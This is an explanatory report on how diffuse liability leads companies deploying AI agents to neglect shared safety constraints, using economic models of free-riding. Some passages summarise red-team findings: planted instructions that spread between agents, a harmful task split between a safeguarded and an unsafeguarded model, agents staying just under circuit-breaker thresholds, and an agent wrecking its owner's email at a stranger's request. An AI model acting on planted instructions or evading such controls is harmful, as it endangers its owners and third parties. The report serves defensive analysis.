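# Diffuse responsibility and free-riding on shared safety constraints among AI agents

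## What are shared safety constraints among AI agents, and who has to keep them?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions such as calling tools, sending messages or making payments with little step-by-step human direction. Many companies now run such agents, and the agents increasingly deal with one another. Some of the harms that can result are preventable only if all or most of the agents follow the same safety rule, which this report calls a shared safety constraint. Each company pays for its own compliance, but much of the protection goes to others, much as a factory that treats its waste water mostly helps the people downstream.

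### Agents, developers and deployers

Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an AI agent takes actions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts, file storage and access to the chat platform Discord, and had twenty researchers spend two weeks probing and trying to break them. Each agent depended on several parties. Some ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus and others on the openly available model Kimi K2.5. OpenClaw, an open-source framework, connected the model to its tools and memory. A human owner configured the agent and decided what it could access.

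The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent, and the deployer is the company or person that puts it to work. (Shapira and colleagues call the company that supplies the model the "provider" and the person who runs the agent the "owner".) A developer can train a safety rule into the model, and a deployer can write one into the agent's instructions or enforce it by withholding permissions. In OpenClaw, the agent can also rewrite its own instruction files. So more than one party is often responsible for keeping a constraint, even when there is only one agent.

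Agents from different companies need a common way to communicate, which technical standards now provide. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, connects AI systems to outside data and tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents exchange messages and tasks. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to produce a financial analysis. The agent uses a second agent to find market news and company filings, a third to extract the revenue figures from them and a fourth to run the trend analysis, then writes the summary itself. The four agents in this example could have different owners. Tomašev and colleagues also expect agents to buy skills directly from one another.

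How much of this already happens is less clear. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) lists trading agents that negotiate on market platforms and personal assistants that arrange appointments between people. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch, according to Shapira and colleagues. But registering on a discussion site is very different from engaging in commerce. Tomašev and colleagues say their framework is meant for a future large-scale network of agents, not the present one.

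### Three constraints that depend on other people's agents

One shared constraint is that an agent should not pass on instructions it has not verified. Language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text, so an agent that reads a web page or a colleague's message may obey a command planted in it. In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, someone other than an agent's owner got it to store a link to a "constitution", a document that person could keep editing from outside. The agent then shared the link with a second agent unprompted, which gave the outsider a way to influence both. If the first agent had kept the rule, the document would have spread no further. Careful deployers elsewhere in the network benefit when others keep the rule, because otherwise bad instructions reach them from agents they have reason to trust. Agents can also pass on warnings. In another case, an agent that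 had refused a suspicious request to move a file told a second agent, which had complied, that the request looked like manipulation, and the second agent said it would stop complying.

Agents may also be subject to a shared rate limit, which caps how many requests or transactions each can make in a given time, or a shared halt signal, which tells them to stop. Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" modeled on those in financial markets. If transactions between agents suddenly surge, for example, the market first slows the fastest agents or charges them more, and in the worst case pauses all non-essential activity. Stopping an agent does not stop work it has already delegated to others, so overseers would have to track and interrupt that work too. A deployer whose agent keeps trading while the others are stopped may profit from the pause. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that agents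 could evade the breakers more subtly by keeping their activity just below the level that triggers them, and they suggest changing the triggers and keeping them secret.

The remaining case is tamper-proof records, where every agent's actions and decisions go into a log that only accepts new entries. Each entry is cryptographically tied to the one before, so later alterations show. The log is meant to help trace a harmful outcome back through a chain of agents to the decision that started it. If one company in the middle of the chain kept no log, the trail may end there, and the careful records on either side lose much of their value.

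The damage one defector does varies across the three cases. A single gap can ruin a trail of records, but a few agents exceeding the rate limit may do little harm if most stay below it.

### Why agents that pass their own tests can fail together

An interaction harm is a harm that several agents produce by acting on one another and that no single agent's action fully explains. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an ambulance through, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. They put the two on the same simulated two-lane road with an ambulance coming up behind. The pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without the special training. Each specialised model was following a good rule, but they had no common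 rule. The models are old, and the researchers say the experiment is simple and may not reflect real driving, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current agents would conflict in this way. The experiment does show a kind of failure that testing either model alone would miss.

A second example, which Hammond and colleagues take from Jones and others, involves safety constraints more directly. An attacker wants vulnerable code. A capable model with strict safeguards refuses to write it, and a weaker model without safeguards lacks the skill, so the attacker gives the difficult but innocent-looking parts of the task to the capable model and the plainly harmful parts to the weaker one. Single models succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, while the combination of Claude 3 Opus and a version of Llama 2 with its safeguards disabled succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The developer of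 the stricter model had kept its constraint, but much of the benefit was lost because of someone else's laxity.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. A system of agents counts as unsafe if, at any step, any agent in it requests a program from a specified set of dangerous ones. The proof uses two numbered families of agents, α and β. Agents α₅ and β₅, for example, are each safe on every possible input when they run alone, but an α and a β running together are unsafe exactly when their numbers match. Testing α₅ alone therefore finds no fault. The proof shows that such pairs can exist, but not how common they are in practice. The paper also observes that a group of agents can be treated as one larger agent. This helps only someone who can examine the whole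 group, and a company that runs one of the agents usually can't.

Hammond and colleagues sort failures of this kind by what the agents want. In miscoordination, the agents want the same thing but fail to achieve it, as in the ambulance example. In conflict, their aims differ and they fail to cooperate. In collusion, they cooperate where they should compete, for instance by keeping prices high. "Conflict" here includes any outcome that could be better for some party without being worse for another, even if no party is hostile. It therefore covers the depletion of a common resource, as well as companies that all neglect a shared safety constraint although they would all be better off if everyone kept it.

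The taxonomy adds seven risk factors that can bring such failures about:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows what another does not;
- network effects, by which a small change in a few agents alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to one another;
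- problems of commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, meaning goals or capabilities that only the group has;
- multi-agent security, meaning attacks that networks of agents make possible.

The obvious remedy is to test the agents together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running all of them in their deployment configuration for many rounds of interaction in a controlled environment, because these failures often take time to build up. A single company can manage this, but as Hammond and colleagues note, developers at different companies would have to coordinate their safety tests, which commercial secrecy hinders.

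*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns developers to set the rules by which agents delegate tasks and share context. It assigns deployers to stay within those rules and test how their agents behave in combination. It lists system-wide controls, and tests across deployments that share models or tools, as joint responsibilities. A shared constraint depends most on these joint tasks, which are also the easiest for any one company to leave to the others.

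### Common rules for a whole population of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* contains the most elaborate proposal for governing a population of agents as a whole. It starts from the hypothesis that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any task that humans routinely perform, might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of narrower agents that together can do what none of them can do alone. Tomašev and colleagues also intend the proposal for ordinary collective harms, so readers who doubt the hypothesis can still take the proposal seriously. They propose that agents trade inside controlled markets, with four layers of defence.

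| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Shape how agents deal with one another | Controlled access to the outside world, circuit breakers, activity records, identities tied to legal owners, deposits that agents stake |
| Baseline agent safety | Set minimum standards for every participant | Resistance to attack, reliable shut-down, containment of each agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Detect new kinds of failure and respond | Live risk indicators, human overseers who can intervene, adversarial testing, forensic tools |
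| Regulatory mechanisms | Supply outside authority and accountability | Liability rules, standards, insurance, international coordination |

Baseline agent safety falls mainly to the companies that build and deploy agents. Other bodies would run much of the remaining safety work, but they too rely on what each company does. For example, an activity record is only as good as what the agents write into it. The argument for having several layers of protection is that one will catch what another misses, but Tomašev and colleagues add that the layers must not tend to fail together. Cost-cutting could make them do so, because a company that spends less on attack resistance may well spend less on logs and monitoring too.

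Tomašev and colleagues write that if safety checks make agents slower and more expensive to run, those agents may lose business to agents without the checks. They suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for, and charges on behaviour that burdens others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a fee that rises with how redundant its additions are. The researchers acknowledge that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance, and that many of the measures have yet to be developed.

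### Many hands and free riders

Charges and penalties require an identifiable party to impose them on. Tomašev and colleagues remark that a "problem of many hands" makes accountability hard to track in large systems of agents. Dennis Thompson used the phrase in the title of a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, whose decisions pass through so many offices that each official can truthfully claim to have done only a part. Nissenbaum (1996) applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a computerized society*, counting it among four barriers to accountability that computers had raised. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) restates the problem as the difficulty of attributing moral responsibility for an outcome that many actors caused.

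Responsibility can be hard to assign even when only one agent acts. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent wrecked its owner's email setup at someone else's request. Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault, and their candidates include the person who made the request, the owner who had set no access controls, the framework's developers who had allowed unrestricted commands, and the company whose training had left the model open to this kind of pressure. The list grows when one agent's action sets off another's. Some contributors may have no assigned role. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that outside firms often make agents' tools, and that the European Union's AI Act counts these firms neither as providers of general-purpose models nor as providers of AI systems. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become "so diffuse as to lose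 its bite".

Four terms from economics and law help to describe what follows for a company's incentives.

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not help provide it, and one member's use of it leaves no less for the others. A network where planted instructions do not spread is close to a public good, because even a company that does not check for them receives fewer when its neighbours check.

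Free-riding means being protected by others' safety work without doing one's own share. Hammond and colleagues expect private actors, left to themselves, to do too little about many multi-agent risks for this sort of reason. They expect companies to supply communication protocols, which make agents more useful and so earn money, but to undersupply tools for monitoring and incident reporting.

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss and one's own care is hard to observe. A standard example is a driver who parks less carefully after buying theft insurance. A deployer is in a similar position if victims or other companies would bear most of the damage and no outsider can see how it has configured its agents.

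Attribution means tracing a harm to a particular party. Incentives depend on the attribution probability, which is the chance that a harm, once it happens, is traced to a given party well enough to penalize that party.

A company pays the full cost of checking the source of instructions, obeying halt signals and keeping full records, but it receives only part of the protection. It is held responsible for a failure only if somebody can trace the failure back to it. It may therefore have little reason to do its part.

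## How does a low chance of being held responsible weaken the incentive to take care?

A company deciding whether to keep a shared safety constraint can compare what the constraint costs with the damages it expects to avoid paying. Those expected damages are often much smaller than the harm the constraint prevents, because the company may escape detection or owe only part of the loss.

### When is the constraint worth keeping?

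A company under strict liability owes damages for harm it caused, whether or not it was careless. Keeping the constraint costs the company c per year and lowers the yearly probability of the harm by d. If the harm would cause a loss of L, the constraint prevents d × L of loss in an average year, so society gains whenever d × L is larger than c.

The company's own calculation is different. It pays only if somebody traces the harm to it, which happens with the attribution probability p, so it saves at most d × p × L. If it then owes only a share s of the loss, it saves d × p × s × L. A company that cares only about money therefore keeps the constraint if

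d × p × s × L ≥ c.

Dividing both sides by d × L gives p × s ≥ c / (d × L), where the right-hand side is the cost of the constraint as a fraction of the loss it prevents. If that fraction is 0.01, an agent can have enough incentive to follow the constraint even when attribution is very poor, but if it is 0.5, p × s must be at least 0.5.

The condition is a simplification. It assumes that the company treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million as a cost of $10,000, that it has enough money to pay, and that damages are its only reason to be careful. It also assumes that p and s are the same whether or not the company complies, which is false under a fault rule, where a company that took the required care owes nothing.

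### Ten deployers and a $100 million loss

Suppose ten deployers each run one agent on a shared network, and the constraint is that no agent passes on instructions it has not verified. If all ten ignore the rule, there is a 6 per cent chance each year of an incident that costs customers and the public $100 million. Each deployer that keeps the rule lowers that chance by half a percentage point, so it falls to 1 per cent if all ten do. Keeping the rule costs each deployer $200,000 a year. (The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

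One deployer's compliance costs $200,000 a year and prevents $500,000 (0.005 × $100 million) of expected loss. If all ten comply, they spend a total of $2 million a year and expected losses fall from $6 million to $1 million, a net gain of $3 million.

Now suppose that investigators can trace an incident to any given deployer one time in four, and that a deployer they trace owes a tenth of the loss. Compliance then saves the deployer 0.005 × 0.25 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $12,500. This is far less than the $200,000 that compliance costs, so the deployer lapses. Compliance would be worth its cost only if the chance of being traced times the share owed (p × s) were at least 0.4, and here it is 0.025.

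The table gives the yearly saving from compliance for one deployer at other values of p and s. Only savings of $200,000 or more are enough.

| Attribution probability (p) | Owes a tenth of the loss | Owes half | Owes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $12,500 | $62,500 | $125,000 |
| 0.5 | $25,000 | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| 1 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |

Either a small share of the loss or a low chance of being traced is enough on its own to make the incentive too weak. Taking care saves a deployer $50,000 if investigators always trace it but it owes only a tenth of the loss, and $125,000 if it would owe the full loss but investigators trace it one time in four. Moderate improvements may also fail to change what the deployer does. If its share stays at a tenth, doubling p from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles the saving to $25,000, and the deployer still does not take care.

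### Poor tracing and small shares are different problems

When tracing is poor, victims bear most of the loss. If p is 0.25 and each of the ten deployers has a one-tenth share, together they expect to pay only a quarter of the damage. Each expects to pay $150,000 a year in damages if they all lapse, but $225,000 if they all comply ($25,000 in damages plus $200,000 for the constraint). The deployers would therefore be worse off if everyone complied, and would turn down even an agreement to comply that bound all of them.

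When tracing is perfect but each deployer's share of the damages is small, the deployers together bear the whole loss. Each expects to pay $600,000 a year if they all lapse, and $300,000, including the cost of the constraint, if they all comply. They would welcome a binding agreement to comply, but each would still gain by breaking it, because lapsing saves $200,000 and adds only $50,000 to its own expected damages. Better tracing would thus give the deployers a common interest in safety without removing each one's incentive to free-ride.

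A deployer can also influence its own p. If the shared constraint is to keep tamper-proof records, complying makes a deployer easier to trace. Suppose good records raise its attribution probability from 0.25 to 0.5, while the other nine deployers keep none. Its expected damages rise from $150,000 a year (6 per cent × 0.25 × $10 million) to $275,000 (5.5 per cent × 0.5 × $10 million). It has paid $200,000 for the records and expects to pay $125,000 more in damages. Liability alone would discourage this deployer from keeping records, even though everyone else would be better off if it did.

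### Can larger damages make up for poor tracing?

An old remedy in law and economics is to make injurers pay more when they often escape liability. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell 1998, Harvard Law Review) argues that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The extra payment offsets the deterrence lost through that chance. *Deterrence and Damages* (Michigan Law Review) calls the usual formula the "multiplier principle", under which the penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of punishment. If that probability is 25 per cent, the penalty is four times the harm.

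Each of the ten deployers has that one-in-four chance of being traced. Multiplying damages by four raises a traced deployer's bill from $10 million to $40 million, so compliance saves each deployer $50,000 a year. That is the same as with perfect tracing and a one-tenth share, and it is still too little. The multiplier makes up for the low chance of being traced (p) but not for the small share of the loss (s). To make compliance pay, a traced deployer's bill would have to be $160 million, which is more than the entire loss and more than many companies could pay.

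*Deterrence and Damages* argues that the multiplier is almost never necessary. Other remedies can deter just as well, often with smaller penalties, and some with penalties below the harm itself. In the ten-deployer example, a deployer's decision depends on the gap between what it expects to pay if it lapses and if it complies. Raising a penalty that falls on compliant and careless deployers alike widens that gap slowly. A fault rule widens it more directly, although a court then has to find out who complied.

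### The developer behind several agents

Suppose one developer's model runs six of the ten agents, and training the rule into the model works as well as all six deployers following it themselves. Then d is three percentage points, and the training prevents $3 million of expected loss a year. Suppose it costs the developer $600,000 a year, half of what the six deployers would spend separately. The developer's threshold for p × s is then 0.2, half the deployer's, so in this respect the developer is a better party to hold responsible.

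But tracing a harm to the developer is harder. Investigators would first have to trace the incident to an agent, then show that the model was at fault and not the deployer's instructions, the permissions it granted or the software around the model. If they manage this one time in twenty, and the developer then owes a tenth of the loss, changing the model saves the developer $15,000 a year. That is little more than the $12,500 that one deployer saved, although the developer's change prevents six times as much harm. Even if the developer owed the entire loss whenever investigators traced it, the change would save it only $150,000 a year, so it would still not make the change.

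If the developer's share matched its share of the agents, at six tenths, it would have enough incentive to take care only if the probability of harm being traced to it were about one third or more. For a deployer with a share of one tenth, even certain tracing would not be enough. So there is a case for tracing harms to models as well as to the companies that run them, if the cost is reasonable.

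The developer's and deployers' work may also overlap. Once a model resists planted instructions well, a deployer's own checks prevent less harm, and a developer that expects deployers to check has less reason to improve the model, so each may leave the work to the other. The example doesn't show this because every compliant agent in it lowers the risk by the same amount.

### Why dividing the loss differently does not help

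A theorem from the economics of teams limits how much a court could fix the problem of small shares by dividing the loss differently. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups whose members produce something together while nobody can observe how hard each one works.

The theorem concerns a team of two or more members, each of whom chooses a level of effort and bears its cost privately. More effort always raises the team's output, but each further unit of effort adds no more output than the last and costs at least as much. Pay can depend only on total output, and the members' pay always adds up to that output, a condition economists call budget balance. The theorem assumes that total output minus the total cost of effort is greatest when every member makes some particular positive effort. It states that under any budget-balanced division of the output, at least one member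 could gain by changing its own effort while the others kept to theirs, so those efforts are not an equilibrium.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes that fill gaps in Holmstrom's proof, begins with a short argument that covers only smooth pay rules. At the efficient level of effort, a little more work by any member adds as much to output as it costs that member. A member will freely choose this level only if its pay rises by a dollar for each extra dollar of output it produces. Since this is true of every member, a team of ten would have to pay out ten dollars for each extra dollar of output, but it has only that one dollar to divide.

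Border labels this a "Fake Proof" because a pay rule need not be smooth. It could, for example, pay a bonus at a target and nothing just below it. The full proof therefore uses a small shortfall in output, say $1. Any member could have caused it, saving about $1 worth of effort. Since nobody knows who did, the rule has to cut everyone's pay by about $1 to deter each of them, which comes to about $10 in a team of ten. Under budget balance, total pay can fall by only $1, so the cuts cannot deter everyone, whether the rule is smooth or not.

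A harm works like lost output. If the deployers' payments add up to the loss, they cannot all bear the full extra loss that their own carelessness causes. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), which applies Holmstrom's theory to AI agents, describes the result as too little effort, because a member with a small share of the return weighs only that share against the full burden of its effort.

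Suppose that in the ten-deployer example every incident can be traced to the group. Complying costs a deployer $200,000 and lowers the chance of an incident by half a percentage point, so a deployer complies only if it would owe at least $40 million after an incident. However a court divides a $100 million loss, at most two deployers can owe that much. For all ten to comply, they would have to owe $400 million in total.

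The example gives a slightly better result than the theorem, because a deployer either complies or does not, and compliance is worth much more than it costs. If two deployers split the loss equally, each would owe $50 million and both would comply. With three, each share would fall to about $33 million, and all would lapse. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) reached a similar conclusion about employment, that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when an employer sees only the team's joint output. They found that data from the US Current Population Survey were consistent with this. Group size also matters in liability for AI agents, although employment contracts are a fairly distant comparison.

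Giving up budget balance removes the obstacle. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed sum that exceeds the cost of its effort if the team reaches the efficient output, and nothing if the team falls short. Any member who slacks loses its whole payment, so nobody slacks. The drawback is that the team always produces more than its members receive. Holmstrom took this as a reason for having an outside owner, who can run a scheme that doesn't balance. He suggested that firms that partly separate ownership from labour would therefore have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among the members.

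The equivalent for accidents is to collect more than the loss. Justia's *Injury and Accident Law* says that, with two injurers, strict liability could give efficient incentives if each faced 100 per cent of the damages instead of sharing them. The ten deployers would then pay a total of $1 billion after a $100 million incident, which is more than enough to deter lapses if tracing is perfect. If the chance of tracing, p, is 0.25, each deployer saves only $125,000 by taking care, and they all still lapse.

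There are two ways around the theorem without collecting extra money, but both are difficult. The first relies on risk aversion. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that a team of risk-averse members can sometimes reach the efficient result with a balanced budget through a "massacre" contract. When output is low, the contract fines every member but one. The fines can go to the remaining member, which balances the budget, and a risk-averse member fears the fine more than it values the chance of receiving the money. However, a large company is probably less afraid of a single loss than an employee is, and it is hard to imagine a court fining nine deployers and giving the money to the tenth.

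Better information about who caused an incident could also strengthen the incentive to take care. The theorem assumes that people can see the joint result but not who contributed what. If investigators could show which deployer's lapse caused an incident, that deployer could owe the whole loss and the others nothing. This is the natural solution for harms that come from one agent, but it is least promising for harms that arise from interactions between agents, where there may be no single lapse to find.

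Even where contributions are visible, dividing liability in proportion to them may have side effects. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (2014) argues that proportional allocation leads strictly liable injurers to behave strategically in ways that make society worse off. An article by Guttel on shared liability accepts that sharing can dilute incentives, but argues that it can also make injurers spend too much on care, whatever the rule for dividing the damages. Too much care is impossible among the ten deployers, since each one's compliance is worth more than it costs however many others comply. It is a more realistic concern where one good safeguard would be enough and several companies might each pay for their own.

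### A model in which checking falls to zero

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to AI agents in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that agents' output will grow much faster than people's capacity to verify it, and that companies will deploy agents without checking their work because the companies keep the gains while others bear much of the risk.

In their model a very large number of deployers each choose an amount of verification, v. Its cost, κ(v), rises faster and faster as v increases. The deployers' combined effort, V, raises the share of agents' work that people can afford to verify, which can be called q. Work that is both unverified and misaligned with what people want is a loss to society, and Catalini and colleagues call it a "leak". If A is the total amount of work agents do and τ is the degree to which they are aligned, from 0 to 1, the leak is (1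 − τ) × (1 − q) × A. Each deployer bears only a fraction ϑ of the leak's cost to society. It verifies up to the point where

κ′(v) = ϑ × (1 − τ) × A × ∂q/∂V.

The deployer adds verification until the cost of a little more equals the leak it would prevent, multiplied by ϑ, the fraction the deployer bears. A planner acting for society would set ϑ to 1. Any lower value gives too little verification, and as ϑ approaches zero, so does verification. Catalini and colleagues expect ϑ to be low when liability is weak, enforcement is lax, or harms are diffuse and delayed.

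The fraction ϑ plays the same role as p × s, which was 0.025 for the ten deployers. The paper models deployers as a continuum, in which each one is infinitely small. Taken literally, this means that one deployer's effort has no effect on the total, so a deployer that benefited only through the total would not verify at all, however large ϑ was. The equation makes better sense as an approximation to a market with many deployers, where ϑ is the share of the whole market's loss that falls on one of them. If payments add up to the loss, ϑ can be at most 0.1 for each of ten equal deployers and at most 0.001 for each of a thousand.

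So better enforcement alone cannot raise ϑ to 1 for everyone. Catalini and colleagues list strict liability, mandatory insurance, audit trails and provenance requirements (records of where an output came from) as ways to make deployers bear the risk. An audit trail can raise p, but it does not raise s when ten companies share the liability, and Holmstrom's theorem applies to those companies as to any other team.

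The smooth decline toward zero also depends on deployers being able to vary how much they verify. The ten deployers have an all-or-nothing choice, and their effort is zero at every value of p × s below 0.4. The all-or-nothing version seems more realistic for a rule like obeying a halt signal, and the smooth version seems more plausible for checking agents' work, which a company can do on a sample.

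More seriously, the argument omits other reasons deployers may have to verify. Catalini and colleagues model a single firm's revenue as depending partly on the share of its output that it can verify, so the firm would earn more by doing some checking even with no liability. But when they work out how much the firm spends on verification, they leave out revenue and keep only the cost of checking and the expected liability. Their conclusion that budgets collapse "toward the minimum feasible level" without liability depends on this simplification. In the ten-deployer example, a deployer whose customers would pay an extra $187,500 a year for a compliant agent would comply, even with p × s at 0.025.

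Catalini and colleagues expect a "lemons market", in which buyers cannot tell verified output from unverified output, so careful sellers get no better price and cheaper sellers drive them out. But elsewhere in the paper, they predict that buyers will pay more for output with credible proof of where it came from. The outcome depends on whether buyers can check the proof and whether they care about the harm in question. A customer has good reason to pay for an accurate financial analysis, but much less reason to pay for an agent that avoids spreading bad instructions to strangers.

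The paper also models a different kind of shared benefit, in which one company's verification helps others by producing tools, precedents and safety knowledge. Complying with a shared constraint protects others directly, by making the harm less likely. Knowledge can spread through a market even if most companies do little to produce it, but the few agents that don't pass on bad instructions provide limited help when most others do. The model is therefore a better guide to spending on safety research and tools than to whether companies obey a common rule.

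The single-firm version also predicts that a deployer will spend more on verification when it has more agents, because it has more liability at stake, and less when its agents are better aligned, because an unchecked agent does less damage. Deployers may therefore respond to developers' alignment improvements by cutting back their own checks, so total risk would fall by less than those improvements suggest.

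So far these results come from a model rather than from evidence about companies. Catalini and colleagues describe this part of their paper as a sketch and leave the full formal treatment to a later version. They predict that companies will hire experts to check agents in fields where failure is expensive for the company, such as healthcare, finance and defence, and will skip the checks where harms are diffuse and penalties small. This prediction could be tested, but a simple comparison between fields wouldn't settle it, because customers and regulators in healthcare also demand more checking for reasons that have little to do with damages. A better test would follow similar companies before and after a change in liability.

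## When does this become a commons problem, and when do firms keep the constraint anyway?

The ten deployers in the example face the same incentive whatever the others do, because each compliant agent lowers the risk by the same half a percentage point. Many shared constraints work differently. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that the shortfall changes when contributions combine differently. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates this with a city that may be defended by one wall whose strength is the total of the builders' work, by a wall that is only as good as its lowest point, or by several walls of which only the highest matters.

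### When efforts add up

A constraint that depends on total effort produces the classic commons problem, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking a little more and all end up worse off. A rate limit is close to this case because the load on a network is the sum of what all the agents send. The ten deployers' original rule also works this way, and all ten lapse.

Varian lets the parties choose how much effort to make, and the result is more lopsided. Each party has a target for total effort, beyond which the cost to it of adding more would exceed the benefit. The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost has the highest target, so it works until total effort reaches that target, and the others do nothing. That party may have the most to lose rather than the lowest cost of effort. Adding more parties of the same kind leaves total effort unchanged, although the efficient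 amount rises because more parties benefit.

### When one lapse ruins the protection

A trail of records through a chain of agents is more like the wall with a low point. Suppose the risk in the example is 1 per cent if all ten deployers comply and 6 per cent if even one lapses. When the other nine comply, the tenth deployer's choice changes the risk by five percentage points instead of half a point. Complying saves it 0.05 × p × s × $100 million, which covers the $200,000 cost if p × s is at least 0.04, a tenth of the old threshold. A deployer that owes a tenth of the loss will comply if investigators can trace an incident to it at least 40 per cent of the time. Holmstrom's obstacle no longer applies either, even though the ten shares still add up to the loss, because his theorem assumes that extra effort by any member always raises output. Here it does so only if everyone else has complied.

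But if some other deployer has lapsed, complying protects nothing. This is a coordination game, in which each party wants to do what it expects the others to do, so "all comply" and "all lapse" are both stable. Hirshleifer found that underprovision is much milder under this weakest-link rule than under the usual summation rule. He suggested that this explains why people are often unselfish in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the three rules in the laboratory and found strong support for the theory, which predicts the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most when only the best contribution counts.

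A shared constraint is harder to maintain across a network of companies. In Varian's model, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the reliability of a weakest-link system. If deployers' costs vary, each newcomer may be the one for which compliance is too expensive, so the system tends to become less reliable as it grows. The chance of an honest mistake also grows. If each of ten deployers independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it can ignore a halt signal, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) raises a similar worry, known as the unilateralist's curse, about the developers of the most advanced models. As the number of well-meaning parties that can act alone on imperfect information increases, so does the chance that one of them does something harmful. (Trout works for a company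 that insures AI risks.)

Making compliance visible should help in a weakest-link system. If one party in Varian's model moves first and the other can see what it did, the system settles on the best of its stable outcomes, because the first party knows that the other will match it. When efforts add up, visibility leaves reliability unchanged or lowers it, because the first party can do nothing and leave the work to the other. Publishing which deployers keep full records therefore looks more promising than publishing which ones stay under a rate limit.

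Varian also concludes that a weakest-link system generally needs a fault rule. In his model, each party can be harmed by the other's lack of care. If strict liability makes one party compensate the other in full, the compensated party no longer has a reason to take care. This is not a problem when one party's effort is enough, but a weakest-link system needs effort from both. Under a fault rule, each party escapes liability only by taking due care, so both taking care becomes a stable outcome.

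### When one volunteer is enough

Some protective acts need to be done only once. If one deployer discovers that a document circulating among agents contains planted commands and warns the network, a second warning adds little. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analysed situations of this kind. Suppose sending the warning costs a deployer $200,000, because it has to stop its agent and investigate, and saves every deployer, including the sender, $1 million. Every deployer wants a warning sent but would prefer that another deployer send it.

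If the deployers cannot communicate and all follow the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for each to volunteer with a certain probability. At that probability each is indifferent between volunteering and waiting, which requires the chance that nobody else volunteers to equal the cost divided by the benefit, here 20 per cent. With n deployers, the chance that nobody at all volunteers is then

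(cost / benefit)^(n / (n − 1)).

With two deployers, each volunteers 80 per cent of the time, and there is a 4 per cent chance that nobody acts. With ten, each volunteers about 16 per cent of the time, and that chance rises to about 17 per cent. In both cases a deployer's expected gain is $800,000, the same as if it always volunteered, so it gains nothing from having nine other potential volunteers. Diekmann connects this result with "diffusion of responsibility", the psychologists Darley and Latané's explanation of why each bystander may leave it to someone else to help.

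Large groups do better in experiments than theory predicts. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that groups with no volunteer became rarer. A model that includes some randomness in people's choices can explain this, since a large group is more likely to contain someone who volunteers when the theory predicts they would wait.

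Some people also like to be the one who helps. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) reports an experiment in which all but one member of each group received $10 and were asked who would give up $1 or $4 to help the one who got nothing. Between 15 and 36 per cent volunteered as soon as they could, depending on the cost and on whether the others would learn who had paid. If each of ten deployers had even a 15 per cent chance of doing the same, at least one would volunteer about 80 per cent of the time. But the share was lowest when helping was expensive and anonymous, and a company facing a $200,000 bill may be even less generous. The paper adds that such volunteers are not enough when a task needs widespread participation, as most shared constraints do.

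The simplest solution is to agree in advance who must send the warning. Diekmann found that the game has a definite rational answer only when the players can communicate freely.

### How a few lapses can tip the rest

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. Screening stops bombs in bags that passengers check in with the airline, but not in bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 had come from another airline. In the paper's example, an airline that does not screen has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a bomb at check-in, and a partner that does not screen adds a 20 per cent chance of receiving one by transfer. An explosion costs 1,000 and screening costs 95.

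If the partner airline screens, screening removes an expected loss of 100, so it is worth its cost of 95. If the partner does not, a transferred bomb may destroy the plane anyway, which reduces the value of screening to 80, less than it costs. So either both airlines screen and pay 95 each, or neither screens and each expects to lose 280. Kunreuther and Heal see the same structure in computer networks, where one insecure machine can compromise the others. An agent that checks the web pages it reads but trusts messages from other agents is in much the same position.

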